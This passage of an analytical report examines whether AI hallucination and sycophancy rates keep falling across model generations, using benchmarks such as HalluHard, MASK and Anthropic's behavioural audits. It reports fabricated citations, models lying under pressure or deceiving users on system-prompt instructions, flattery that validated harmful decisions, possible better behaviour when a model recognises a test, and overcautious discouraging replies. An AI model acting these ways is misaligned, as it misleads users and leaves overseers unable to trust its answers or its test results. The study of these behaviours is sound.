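HalluHard also defines failure more strictly. A true claim fails if the cited paper doesn't support it, whereas OpenAI's grader looks for factual errors. A 60% failure rate on HalluHard therefore means that a reader who followed the citations would often be unable to confirm what the model wrote, not that 60% of the claims are false. OpenAI counts false reports of completed actions, such as claiming to have run a tool, in a separate measure of deception.

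The HalluHard grader also makes mistakes. Two people labelled more than 120 claims from ten responses, and the grader agreed with them on 97.0% of references and on 87.9% of decisions about whether the source supported the claim. The two people agreed with each other on 92.5% of those decisions. If every disagreement about support were a false alarm, and such disagreements were equally common in the full test, they would add about 12 percentage points to the failure rate. That can't explain a rate of 60%, but it could make failure rates appear to level off once models reach about 15%.

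Long conversations can raise the rate further, because earlier mistakes remain in the model's input. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer reappeared later in the conversation. In programming, though, the rate fell over the three turns, probably because the follow-up questions were narrower.

Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions, some about invented artworks and papers and others about real but little-known ones. The models tended to abstain on the invented items and guess on the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that a model has seen traces of an obscure paper in training, so a guess has some chance of being right. This fits Kalai and colleagues' account of why models guess.

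A test of questions about absent facts can therefore produce very low rates. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) tested 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on sets of documents generated from a database of made-up facts. Some questions were about details that a particular document left out. Others were about people or things that appeared in none of the documents. Any specific answer to these is a fabrication, so scoring them needs no grading model. With 32,000 tokens of documents, or very roughly 24,000 words, the best model, GLM 4.5, fabricated 1.19% of its answers, and the median model fabricated about 25%.

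Roig ran each model at four temperatures (temperature controls how random the output is), sometimes on several kinds of hardware. The 1.19% is GLM 4.5's lowest result from these runs, so it slightly understates how often the model fabricates. At temperature zero, its fabrication rate was 1.59% on one kind of server and 1.88% on another. Most models also fabricated more often when given more text. At 128,000 tokens, GLM 4.5's lowest rate was 3.19%, and none of the 11 models tested at 200,000 tokens had a rate below 10%.

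An earlier and smaller study that used the same method, *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026), found no fabrication by GLM 4.5 at 32,000 tokens. It also found a rate of 40.9% for Qwen3 Next 80B at that length, where Roig's best result for the model was 7.0%. The two studies agreed closely on DeepSeek V3 at 128,000 tokens, with 30.4% and 30.5%. Roig used many more questions, so the newer figures are probably more reliable, and a zero from a small test is weak evidence that the true rate is zero.

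### What web search changes

Search roughly halves the share of ordinary ChatGPT responses with errors, from 10.9% to 5.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. On HalluHard, it cut Opus 4.5's rate by half and GPT-5.2's by less than a third. The effect depends on the subject. Opus 4.5's rate fell from 85.6% to 29.2% on medical guidelines, but only from 44.8% to 33.0% on legal cases. With search on, GPT-5.2's rate rose by two percentage points on legal cases, and Opus 4.5's rose by three in programming. Both increases are small enough to be chance.

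On the research questions, Fan and colleagues counted wrong citations, such as an invented legal case, separately from sources that didn't support the claim. A claim can fail both ways. Subtracting the claims with wrong citations from all failed claims leaves those whose source is real but doesn't support them.

| Share of claims on research questions | GPT-5.2 Thinking, search off | GPT-5.2 Thinking, search on | Opus 4.5, search off | Opus 4.5, search on |
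|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong citation | 28.1% | 6.4% | 38.6% | 7.0% |
| Correct citation, claim not supported | 47.2% | 46.2% | 45.4% | 22.6% |
| All failures | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |

For GPT-5.2, search removed most of the wrong citations but left the unsupported claims almost unchanged. In nearly nine-tenths of the remaining failures, the model cites a real source that doesn't contain the claim. These failures are harder to notice because a reader has to read the source, not just check that it exists.

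For Opus 4.5, search halved the rate of unsupported claims and cut the total failure rate by nearly two-thirds. Fan and colleagues note that Claude cited more encyclopedia pages and GPT-5.2 more research papers. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links they found, so GPT-5.2 may have cited papers it had seen only in summary. If so, many of these failures come from immature engineering, and a better document reader would remove them. Fan and colleagues expect obscure facts to remain difficult, because new ones keep appearing.

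Search also matters less when the model already knows the answers. OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)* reports hallucination rates of 0.7% and 0.8% for gpt-5-thinking on the two parts of LongFact, compared with 1.1% and 1.4% without search. On FActScore, another test that checks long answers fact by fact, search lowered the rate from 3.7% to 1.0%.

### Rates across generations

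OpenAI has published two sets of error rates on ordinary ChatGPT prompts that can't be treated as one trend. In the chart from the GPT-5 release, OpenAI found errors in 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims and major errors in 4.8% of its responses. In the GPT-5.2 card, according to Aigazine, the figures for the same model are 1.1% of claims and 7.3% of responses. Search was on in both tests, but the rate per claim was three-quarters lower in the second and the rate per response was half again as high. Comparing o3's 12.7% of claims in the first set with GPT-5.2's 0.8% in the second would show a sixteenfold improvement, much of it due to the change of test.

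The table below lists the two sets separately. "Falling" means that the newest model's rate is clearly lower than the first model's, and "reversed" means that it is clearly higher. "Cannot tell" means that chance could explain the change or that closely related results conflict. The verdicts don't address whether rates level off above zero. A dash means that OpenAI's results don't include a sample size.

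| Test and unit | Models, in order | Failure rates | Sample per model | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT prompts (GPT-5 release), search on, responses | o3, GPT-5 Thinking | 22.0%, 4.8% | – | Falling |
| Same test | GPT-4o, GPT-5 main | 20.6%, 11.6% | – | Falling |
| ChatGPT prompts (GPT-5.2 release), search on, responses | GPT-5, 5.1 and 5.2 Thinking | 7.3%, 8.8%, 5.8% | Thousands of prompts | Cannot tell |
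| Same test, claims | GPT-5, 5.1 and 5.2 Thinking | 1.1%, 1.5%, 0.8% | Thousands of prompts | Cannot tell |
| Same test, search off, responses | GPT-5, 5.1 and 5.2 Thinking | 16.8%, 12.7%, 10.9% | Thousands of prompts | Falling |
| SimpleQA, all questions | o4-mini, GPT-5 Thinking mini | 75%, 26% | 4,326 questions | Falling |
| Charts with the image removed, lenient format, questions | GPT-5.1 and 5.2 Thinking | 34%, 54% | – | Reversed |
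| HalluHard, search off, claims and programming responses | GPT-5 and 5.2 Thinking | 64.8%, 53.8% | Up to 4,500 claims and 600 responses | Falling |
| Absent facts, 32,000 tokens, answers | GLM 4.5, 4.6, 4.7 | 1.2%, 7.0%, 16.3% | 1,008 answers | Reversed |
| Same test | DeepSeek V3, V3.1 | 26.5%, 6.4% | 1,008 answers | Falling |
| Same test | Qwen 2.5 32B, Qwen3 32B | 21.4%, 21.0% | 1,008 answers | Level |
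| Same test | MiniMax M2, M2.1 | 6.5%, 5.1% | 1,008 answers | Cannot tell |

The search-off rates for GPT-5, 5.1 and 5.2 Thinking come from Mashable's account of the system card, as relayed in the blog post *GPT‑5.2* (2025). The sample size for the last four rows is inferred from the published percentages, which fit 1,008 answers. Roig asked every question eight times, so that would be 126 questions.

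GPT-5.1 did worse than GPT-5 with search on and better with search off. The rise with search on may be due to chance. If OpenAI used 2,000 prompts per model, the difference between the two models' rates is 1.5 percentage points, with a sampling error of about 0.9 points (the square root of the sum of the models' squared sampling errors). The later fall from 8.8% for GPT-5.1 to 5.8% for GPT-5.2 is more than three times its sampling error, so it is probably real. But GPT-5.2 is only 1.5 points below GPT-5, which is slightly less than two sampling errors. OpenAI compares GPT-5.2 Thinking with its predecessors on this test and calls it "on par with (or slightly better)", which is more cautious than the headlines about a fall of 30% to 40%.

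The figures for the newest data point also differ between sources. OpenAI's launch post gives GPT-5.2 Thinking error rates of 6.1% with search and 12.0% without, while the figures attributed to the system card are 5.8% and 10.9%. OpenAI used the maximum reasoning effort for the launch figures and warned that the models that detect errors can make mistakes. The two figures without search differ by 1.1 points, and the improvement from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 is 0.7 points using the launch post figure or 1.8 using the system card figure.

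HalluHard gives firmer evidence of progress from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, because the rate fell by between 9 and 13 points in all four subjects. Errors in the five claims sampled from each answer may share a cause, as may errors across the three answers in a conversation. A cautious reader might therefore count each conversation as one observation, but the average fall of 11 points would still be nearly four times its sampling error.

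That fall is proportionally modest, though. GPT-5.2's rate is 17% lower than GPT-5's on HalluHard, compared with 35% lower on ordinary prompts without search. A mixture of easy and hard cases would produce faster progress on ordinary prompts, although the two tests also differ in their units and graders. At 17% a step, halving the HalluHard rate would take nearly four steps.

Reasoning effort can shift a HalluHard rate by a similar amount. On legal cases, GPT-5.2 failed 46.4% of the time without reasoning, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. The rise from low to medium is probably due to chance or to the longer answers that come with more reasoning. For Opus 4.5, effort made almost no difference, with rates between 44.7% and 46.2%. Because shifts can be as large as GPT-5.2's, a series should keep to one setting.

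The GLM series, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, is the clearest reversal. At 32,000 tokens, fabrication became more common with each of the two updates, rising from about 12 answers in 1,008 for GLM 4.5 to 164 for GLM 4.7. Repeated runs of the same question are not independent, but each increase is more than twice its sampling error even if each of the 126 questions is counted only once. At 128,000 tokens, the rates were 3.2% for GLM 4.5, 13.8% for GLM 4.6 and 10.4% for GLM 4.7. At 200,000 tokens, which is more text than GLM 4.5 can take, GLM 4.6 fabricated 69.5% of answers and GLM 4.7 fabricated 46.7%. GLM 4.7 therefore fabricated less than GLM 4.6 on long documents but more on short ones. Roig's data don't show whether the developer's changes for longer documents caused the rise on shorter ones.

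MiniMax's models reversed in the other direction. M2.1 fabricated less than M2 at 32,000 tokens but more at 128,000 (9.7% compared with 7.2%). A buyer who compared them at only one length would be wrong about which model fabricated less at the other.

DeepSeek V3.1 fabricated far fewer answers than V3 on two kinds of server, even though its measured rate differed widely between them. V3 fabricated about 29% of answers on both. At temperature zero, V3.1 fabricated 6.35% on one and 14.38% on the other, so the update cut fabrication by either more than three-quarters or about half. Roig suspects that the two servers used different versions of the software that runs the model. A difference of that size could easily have hidden a smaller improvement.

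Meta's Llama models show that finding facts and declining to invent them are separate skills. Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered 90% of questions about a single document, but in the same run it fabricated answers to 53% of questions about facts that were absent from the text. If a new generation of models reads better than the last, that is therefore only weak evidence that it fabricates less.

### Falls that come from abstaining

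Scores improved more on AA-Omniscience than on any other test here, although the comparison is between the best models at different dates, not successive models from one developer. It tests what a model knows without help. When the test came out in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that the best models scored only slightly above zero, so they were right about as often as they were wrong. Shortly afterwards, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that four of 40 models had positive scores, with Google's Gemini 3 Pro first at 13. On the October 2026 version, Artificial Analysis gives Google's Gemini 4 Carbon a score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 46. That version, v1.1, leaves out questions that had become too easy, which lowers most models' scores, so the change of test doesn't explain the improvement.

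Written as a formula, the test's hallucination rate is:

h = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

Artificial Analysis lists Carbon's rate as 11%. The score and the rate together are enough to work out the share of all questions that it gets wrong. Let c be the share of right answers and w the share of wrong ones. As fractions, the score is S = c − w, and the definition gives w = h(1 − c). Substituting the second into the first and solving for c gives:

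c = (S + h) / (1 + h)

For Carbon this is (0.54 + 0.11)/1.11, or about 59% right. Carbon is therefore wrong on about 5% of all questions. The same kind of arithmetic gives the other rows below, which may not add up to 100% because of rounding.

| Model | Version of the test | Right | Wrong | Partly right or abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | v1 | 39% | 39% | 22% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | v1 | 53% | 40% | 7% |
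| Claude Fable 5.1 | v1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | v1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% |

Between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 4 Carbon, the share of right answers rose by about six points, while the share of wrong answers fell by about 35 points. Most of the drop in wrong answers must therefore come from Carbon declining to answer questions it can't answer correctly. Gemini 3 Pro gave a wrong answer to about 85% of the questions it didn't get right, while Carbon did so for 11%. A developer can make this kind of change within a year by rewarding abstention, without teaching the model many new facts. A high fabrication rate on questions answered from memory is therefore poor evidence of a permanent floor.

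The most accurate model fabricates more than some less accurate ones. In every hundred questions, Fable 5.1 gets about nine more right than Carbon, but also about 17 more wrong. On these questions, a user should prefer Carbon if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has an even lower hallucination rate of 4%, but its score isn't among the three highest, so it can't have answered more than about 49% of questions correctly.

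A ranking by hallucination rate alone can therefore be misleading. On a June 2026 version of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, as the lowest at 1%, followed by two models at 12% and 13%. In April, it had listed Grok 4.20 as the lowest at 17%. The drop from 17% to 1% in two months reflects only the addition of a model that rarely gives wrong answers, perhaps because it leaves most questions unanswered.

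The hallucination rate of 0% that Artificial Analysis listed for Claude 4.1 Opus in March is probably a mistake. A model that never answers wrongly has a score equal to its accuracy. Claude 4.1 Opus scored 4.8 soon after the test launched, so a 0% rate would mean it answered only about 5% of questions correctly.

The October scores don't seem to depend on models having seen the questions in training. Artificial Analysis publishes some of the questions and keeps the rest private. Across 86 models, scores on the two sets had a correlation of 0.991, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship, and differed by 0.2 points on average.

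### Applying the decision rule

Suppose a floor of 1% of responses would change a decision, so m is 1%. The longest series the rule can use without adjustment is GPT-5, 5.1 and 5.2 Thinking on ordinary ChatGPT prompts. The first formula, without a floor, has two unknowns, and the second, with a floor, has three. GPT-5 and 5.1 are too few to fit the second formula, so it can't be used to predict the rate for GPT-5.2. The rule needs at least four generations, three to fit the second formula and a fourth to test it.

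The rates measured without search fit a wide range of floors, including zero, so we cannot tell from them whether the failure rate levels off above zero. A curve with a floor of 9.5% passes exactly through the measured rates of 16.8%, 12.7% and 10.9%, but a curve with an adjustable floor can pass through any three points that fall by less each time. A curve with no floor that falls by 20% per generation gives 16.5%, 13.2% and 10.6%, each within one standard error of the measured rate, given 2,000 prompts per model. Floors up to about 12% also fit acceptably. Replacing the last point with the 12.0% in OpenAI's launch post would move the best-fitting floor from 9.5% to 11.9%.

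With search on, the rate rises and then falls, and neither formula can describe that. It is possible to add a fourth generation by combining the comparisons within each release, as in the example with models A, B and C. Setting o3's rate to 100 gives this series:

| | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses with a major error | 100 | 22 | 26 | 17 |
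| Incorrect claims | 100 | 35 | 48 | 26 |

The method's assumption of equal proportional changes is doubtful here because the two versions of the test gave such different rates for GPT-5 Thinking. Taken at face value, the series drops sharply once and then looks level. After GPT-5.1, an analyst might have put the floor at about 24 on this scale, or 8% of responses. The next release, GPT-5.2, had a rate of 5.8%, which is more than three sampling errors lower if OpenAI used 2,000 prompts. The verdict for this series is still "cannot tell".

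The three GLM models also don't show whether fabrication rates fall towards zero or level off above it. At 32,000 tokens, the rate rose from each model to the next, so there is no decline to extrapolate. The rise shows that a developer's newer model can do worse than its predecessor, but not how low the rate of its next model could be.

OpenAI's later results don't extend the series, because the hallucination section of the GPT-5.6 card is about conversations in which users had flagged errors, and the everyday rate can't be calculated from those. But OpenAI has seven generations of models it could test: GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2, 5.4, 5.5, 5.6 Sol and 6 Astra. Running them all on the same 2,000 ordinary prompts would produce as much data as in the seven-generation example, where the chance of detecting a 1% floor was about 90%. OpenAI already makes similar comparisons for disallowed content, and the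 GPT-5.6 card reports results for five successive generations on the same set of prompts.

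## What the sycophancy data show

Most published measures of sycophancy fall from one model to the next, as most fabrication rates do. The evidence on sycophancy is thinner than the evidence on fabrication, because many results are average scores or percentage changes, which can't be converted into failure rates, and none of the series below covers more than three generations.

### Why sycophancy is hard to count

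Evaluators can check a birthday against an answer key, but there is no answer key for how much praise a short story deserves or whether someone should leave their partner. To measure sycophancy in such cases, they have to use another standard, which depends on the form the sycophancy takes.

Giving way on facts is the easiest form of sycophancy to score. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 includes results from MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge). An evaluator finds out what a model believes, puts the model under pressure from a user or a system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to the model), and counts a lie if the model then contradicts that belief. The evaluator doesn't need to know the truth, because the model is scored against its own stated belief. A model that is sincerely mistaken therefore passes, and so does one that avoids the question.

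Measuring how often a model praises weak work requires judging how good the work is. Anthropic has another model make this judgment, and for this purpose defines sycophancy as unprompted excessive praise or validation of bad ideas. It scores encouragement of delusions separately, as an extreme case.

The third form is validating harmful plans, such as telling someone it sounds right to quit their job tomorrow with nothing lined up. Evaluators usually don't know the outcome, so they judge how the model handled the conversation. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes a classifier that checks whether Claude is willing to push back, keeps its position when challenged, gives praise in proportion to merit, and speaks frankly whatever the person wants to hear. Under this standard, agreeing that a user's partner is "definitely gaslighting" them is sycophantic even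 if the claim is true, because Claude has heard only one side.

Sycophancy can also build up over a conversation. In one exchange Anthropic describes, a user asked whether their texts were anxious and clingy, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reversed its assessment when the user pushed back. Claude Opus 4.7 explained that the texts weren't clingy but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. A test with one question and one answer can't detect a reversal like Sonnet's. If a test counts whole conversations instead, the failure rate depends on how long people keep talking, just as an error rate per response depends on how many claims each response contains.

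Users' ratings are a poor substitute for a grader. Anthropic analyzed 1.5 million Claude conversations and found rare cases where the model undermined a user's ability to make decisions, according to The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"*. The affected users initially rated those conversations positively.

### The GPT-4o update and OpenAI's measurements

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more agreeable. According to The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update*, the chatbot reinforced users' doubts, encouraged impulsive decisions and, in one experiment, applauded acute psychotic episodes. One Reddit user said ChatGPT had supported their decision to stop taking a medicine. OpenAI withdrew the update after three days. According to the news site Infobae, the company later said it had given too much weight to users'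 immediate ratings, such as a thumbs up.

OpenAI's tests had not stopped the release. In an account quoted by Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, the company said that its offline evaluations, which use prepared messages instead of live conversations, generally looked good. The few people who tried the new model in A/B tests, which give different users different versions of a product, seemed to like it. Some expert testers had reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. A set of tests can therefore show steady progress while a model gets worse in a way that the tests don't cover. The Decoder reports that OpenAI afterwards said excessive agreeableness would be enough to block a launch.

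OpenAI published two measurements of sycophancy for GPT-5. The first is an offline test on a fixed set of messages that could draw out a bad response. On this test, gpt-5-main scored 0.052, 64% lower than GPT-4o's 0.145. The baseline was the most recent GPT-4o at the time, not the version OpenAI had withdrawn, so the improvement isn't just a recovery from the April update. gpt-5-thinking scored 0.040, but OpenAI gives no score for its predecessor, o3, to compare it with.

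The second measurement comes from early A/B tests on live traffic. In a random sample of responses, sycophancy was 69% less common with gpt-5-main than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paid users. These falls are slightly larger than the fall in the average score, which suggests that sycophantic responses became rarer and not just milder. But OpenAI calls the results preliminary and gives only the relative change, so a fall of 69% could be from 10% to 3.1%, or from 1% to 0.31%.

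The offline score may also exaggerate the improvement. During training, OpenAI graded GPT-5's responses for sycophancy and used the grades as a reward. If OpenAI used a similar grader for the test, the model may have learned partly to avoid whatever that grader scores as sycophantic. The live measurement would have the same weakness if it relied on a similar grader. A stronger check would use human graders who knew nothing about the training to score a sample of responses from both models.

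OpenAI has since published results on related behaviour, but they can't extend this series. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, from October 2025, describes work with more than 170 mental health experts on recognising distress and directing people to real-world support. OpenAI says this work reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%. OpenAI also added a test of emotional reliance, but a model can encourage someone to rely on it without flattering them, so emotional reliance is a different failure with a different rate. In August 2026, OpenAI said an updated GPT-5.6 Sol would offer a correction when agreeing wasn't useful. Business Today's *OpenAI rolls out GPT 5.6 Luna as default ChatGPT model* quotes the claim, which includes no figure.

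### Sycophancy in personal guidance

Anthropic's study of personal guidance reports the rate of sycophancy per conversation. The researchers sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. In around 38,000 of these, or 6%, people asked what they should do in their own lives. A classifier labelled each of those conversations by subject and by whether Claude had been sycophantic.

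Claude was sycophantic in 9% of the conversations, but in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. Conversations about relationships made up 12% of the total and about a third of the sycophantic ones. Without them, the overall rate would be about 7%. The overall rate therefore understates the risk of sycophancy for someone who wants advice about a partner.

Anthropic points to pushback as one reason for the high rate in relationship conversations. Users pushed back in 21% of them, compared with an average of 15% in other subjects. Across all subjects, Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without.

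The extra pushback explains very little of the gap, however. With sycophancy rates of 18% with pushback and 9% without, raising the share of conversations with pushback from 15% to 21% would increase sycophancy by only about half a percentage point. Relationship conversations must differ in some other way. Claude may be more sycophantic in them because it hears only one side of the story, a possibility Anthropic also raises. It often agreed outright that the other person was in the wrong, or helped users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

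The rates also depend on the classifier, which was another Claude model, Sonnet 4.5. The researchers checked a small subset of its grades by hand. If the classifier wrongly flagged 3% of acceptable conversations and missed no sycophantic ones, the true overall rate would be about 6% instead of 9%. It may also make more mistakes in some subjects than others. People disagree about how frankly a chatbot should challenge a religious belief, so the 38% rate for spirituality depends more on the classifier's standard than a rate for factual questions would.

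To reduce sycophancy in later models, Anthropic identified the kinds of pushback that had led to it and built artificial training conversations around them. It then tested Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview on real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic, giving each model part of the conversation as if it had written the earlier replies. Opus 4.7's sycophancy rate in relationship guidance was half that of Opus 4.6, and the model also improved across the other subjects.

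This test has two biases that work in opposite directions. Like other tests built from older models' failures, it tends to exaggerate a newer model's improvement. But it also starts the new model partway through a sycophantic conversation, which makes failure more likely because Claude tends to stay consistent with what it has already written. The result is decent evidence of improvement in difficult conversations, but it doesn't show how often Opus 4.7 is sycophantic in ordinary ones. As Anthropic acknowledges, it also doesn't show that the new training data caused the improvement, because many other things changed between the models.

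### Claude models across generations

Anthropic's broadest test of sycophancy is part of an automated behavioural audit. One model, the investigator, probes the model under test in about 1,450 scenarios, each run twice. The investigator can play the user, write the system prompt, supply tools, and rewind the conversation to try something else. A second model, the judge, scores the transcripts on several dozen kinds of behaviour, including sycophancy.

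The judge scores nearly every transcript for every behaviour, even where the behaviour is unlikely to come up, so the average score is hard to interpret. Suppose only one scenario in 20 gives a model a chance to flatter someone, and the model does so in half of those. It would be sycophantic in 2.5% of all sessions but in 50% of those where it had the chance. Anthropic says the scores are mainly useful for comparing models.

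By this measure, Sonnet 5 is less sycophantic than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6. People who tried it before release also noticed less sycophancy. But comparing it with models in other system cards is risky. Anthropic used a different investigator for Sonnet 5 than for the card on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and says this makes the new results incomparable with the earlier ones for Mythos 5, so the two cards can't be treated as one continuous series.

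Sonnet 5 speculated that it was being tested in about 6% of the transcripts, significantly more often than earlier models did, though mostly in the most extreme scenarios. Other measurements suggest that it can tell fully artificial conversations from real ones. Anthropic has so far found only modest effects on behaviour from this awareness, but some of the fall in sycophancy could still come from the model behaving better when it recognises a test.

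MASK gives rates, which are easier to compare. Anthropic reports them for seven models, with 904 prompts each. Sonnet 5 had the lowest lying rate at 3.1%, down from 13.3% for Sonnet 4.6. The Opus rate stayed at 9.8% from version 4.6 to 4.7, then fell to 6.1% in 4.8. That fall is almost three times its sampling error, so it is probably real.

Among the Mythos models, however, the lying rate rose from 4.4% of prompts for Mythos Preview to 8.6% for Mythos 5, an increase of more than three times the sampling error. Mythos 5 also lied almost three times as often as Sonnet 5, even though it is much more capable. On this test, more capable models aren't reliably more honest under pressure.

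Part of the difference may come from Sonnet 5 avoiding questions. On AA-Omniscience, the test of difficult factual questions, Sonnet 5 declined to answer 26.6% of the time and Mythos 5 declined 5.7% of the time. Anthropic staff also complained that Sonnet 5 hedged too much on factual questions. If Sonnet 5 is equally evasive under pressure, it will contradict its beliefs less often without telling users the truth more often. A separate count of evasions would show whether this is happening. Anthropic also used MASK's public prompts rather than its private ones, so models may have seen some of them during training.

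In the audit from the same card, Sonnet 5 was more likely than Sonnet 4.6 to follow system-prompt instructions to deceive users, for example by promoting a product without revealing that it had been told to, though such behaviour was still rare. Yet Sonnet 5 improved greatly on MASK, which also includes pressure from system prompts. A model can evidently become more resistant to one kind of pressure while becoming less resistant to another.

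The table uses the same verdicts as the fabrication table, and a dash again means no sample size is available. It also includes the Gemini scores from *The Granularity Gap*, an independent comparison in which sycophancy rose and then fell back.

| Test and unit | Models, in order | Results | Sample per model | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's offline test, average score | GPT-4o, GPT-5 main | 0.145, 0.052 | – | Falling |
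| OpenAI's live traffic, responses | GPT-4o, GPT-5 main | Down 69% (free users), 75% (paid users) | – | Falling |
| Anthropic's audit, average score | Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 | Lower for Sonnet 5 | About 2,900 sessions | Falling |
| Relationship guidance, continued conversations | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Down by half | – | Falling |
| MASK, prompts | Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 | 13.3%, 3.1% | 904 prompts | Falling |
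| Same test | Opus 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 | 9.8%, 9.8%, 6.1% | 904 prompts | Falling |
| Same test | Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 | 4.4%, 8.6% | 904 prompts | Reversed |
| *The Granularity Gap*, average score | Three Gemini generations | 1.43, 1.83, 1.48 | – | Cannot tell |

Developers ran every test in the table except the last. They also chose which models to compare, and in two cases they had trained the newer model specifically to do better on the behaviour being tested. The falls in six of the eight comparisons are therefore weaker evidence of a general trend than they seem.

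### Overcorrection

A model that criticised everything would have a sycophancy rate of zero, just as a model that never answered questions would never make up an answer. The sycophancy rate can therefore fall because a model has become better at recognising bad ideas, or because it has become more critical of all ideas.

This invented example shows the second case. A model reads 100 plans in five groups of 20. The chance that a plan is bad is 5% in the first group, then 20%, 50%, 80% and 95% in the others. The model estimates these chances correctly and objects to every plan whose chance of being bad is above some threshold.

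| The model objects if the chance is above | 90% | 60% | 30% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad plans validated | 31 | 15 | 5 | 1 |
| Good plans discouraged | 1 | 5 | 15 | 31 |

If four successive models used these four thresholds, their sycophancy rate would appear to improve greatly, though none would be better at judging plans. Better judgment would lower either the sycophancy rate or the rate of needless discouragement without raising the other, so the two should be reported together.

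In its audit, Anthropic measures "wet blanket" behaviour, meaning an excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising tone. Sonnet 5 is slightly worse than Sonnet 4.6 on this measure, which Anthropic suggests may be linked to its improvement on sycophancy. Sonnet 5 refuses harmless requests about as often as Sonnet 4.6 does, so the change is more in its tone than in its willingness to help. Early users found it cooler and more reserved in personal conversations.

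Anthropic describes the fall in sycophancy as marked and the rise in discouragement as slight. That would fit a model that has better judgment and has also become somewhat more critical. But the two scores are averages over scenarios that offer different numbers of opportunities for each failure, so we can't tell from them how many users gained an honest answer for each one who was needlessly discouraged.

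A more recent case is harder to interpret. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind ChatGPT's free version, to make its answers shorter and less flattering. Infobae reports that the new version has higher factual error rates than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures. Its error rates are still lower than those of GPT-5.6 Luna, the August model. OpenAI shows the rates only in a chart, without exact figures in the text.

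Other scores fell too. On HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health questions, the average answer became about 12% shorter, and the score adjusted for length fell from 50.4 to 48.2. On the harder version of the test, the score fell from 27.2 to 22.8. On OpenAI's test of mental health conversations, it fell from 51.7 to 48.7. The last drop is about twice its sampling error, if the scores for both versions of the model have the error of roughly one point that OpenAI gives for the new one.

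If a model shortens its answers by cutting mainly correct claims, its error rate per claim could rise, but the share of its responses that contain an error should fall slightly. In its August update, OpenAI counted factual errors both per claim and per response on three sets of prompts, for six measures in all. If the October measures are the same six, the rise in all of them means that the model made more mistakes and didn't just leave out correct claims.

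However, the update doesn't show that reducing flattery causes factual errors, because OpenAI also made the answers shorter at the same time. To separate the two effects, OpenAI could train one version only to write shorter answers and another only to flatter less, and run the same tests on both. Mixed, a technology site that Infobae cites, points out that OpenAI's announcement includes no comparative results for the reduction in flattery, so only the loss of factual accuracy is documented.

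### Whether sycophancy has a floor

None of these tests covers enough generations to establish a floor for sycophancy. The decision rule requires at least four generations of one sequence, and the longest series here have three. The verdict for the Opus models on MASK is "cannot tell". Their rate stayed at 9.8% for two generations and then fell to 6.1%, which fits neither a steady decline nor one that slows towards a floor.

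Sonnet 5 lied on about 28 of the test's 904 prompts, and the 95% Wilson interval for its rate runs from 2.2% to 4.4%. If all Claude models share a floor on these prompts, it is therefore probably below 4.4%. This limit does not apply to relationship advice, where the failure is different and the measured rate is many times higher.

Running MASK on Opus 4.5, 5 and 5.5 would be fairly easy and would extend the series to six generations. Anthropic used the public prompts, so outsiders could do this for any models they can still access. But a 1% failure rate on 904 prompts is only about nine failures per model, so looking for a floor that low would require several times as many prompts.

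Personal guidance would need its own data series, with a separate sycophancy rate for each subject. If training on people's approval keeps sycophancy high only where users most want agreement, the overall rate could fall for years while the rate in relationship conversations stayed near 25%. Anthropic could test this by giving every Opus model the same opening messages on each subject and having people grade the replies for flattery and needless discouragement.

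## Why rare failures can matter more than the average

Even a clearly falling failure rate doesn't guarantee less harm, because harm also depends on how much people use the system, how long its tasks are, how much damage each failure does, and whether many failures happen at once.

### Exposure

Exposure is the number of opportunities to fail that a deployment creates:

expected failures = failure rate × exposure

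A model that fails in 0.1% of conversations will fail about a million times in a billion conversations. The same rate looks negligible to someone who has 100 conversations a year, because that person can expect one failure in ten years.

Exposure can also grow faster than the failure rate falls. In this invented example, each generation halves the rate while use triples.

| Generation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
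|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.025% | 0.0125% |
| Conversations | 1 billion | 3 billion | 9 billion | 27 billion |
| Failures | 1 million | 1.5 million | 2.25 million | 3.4 million |

The number of failures falls only if the failure rate shrinks by a larger factor than use grows. Use triples with each generation, so if the rate levelled off above zero, the number of failures would triple too.

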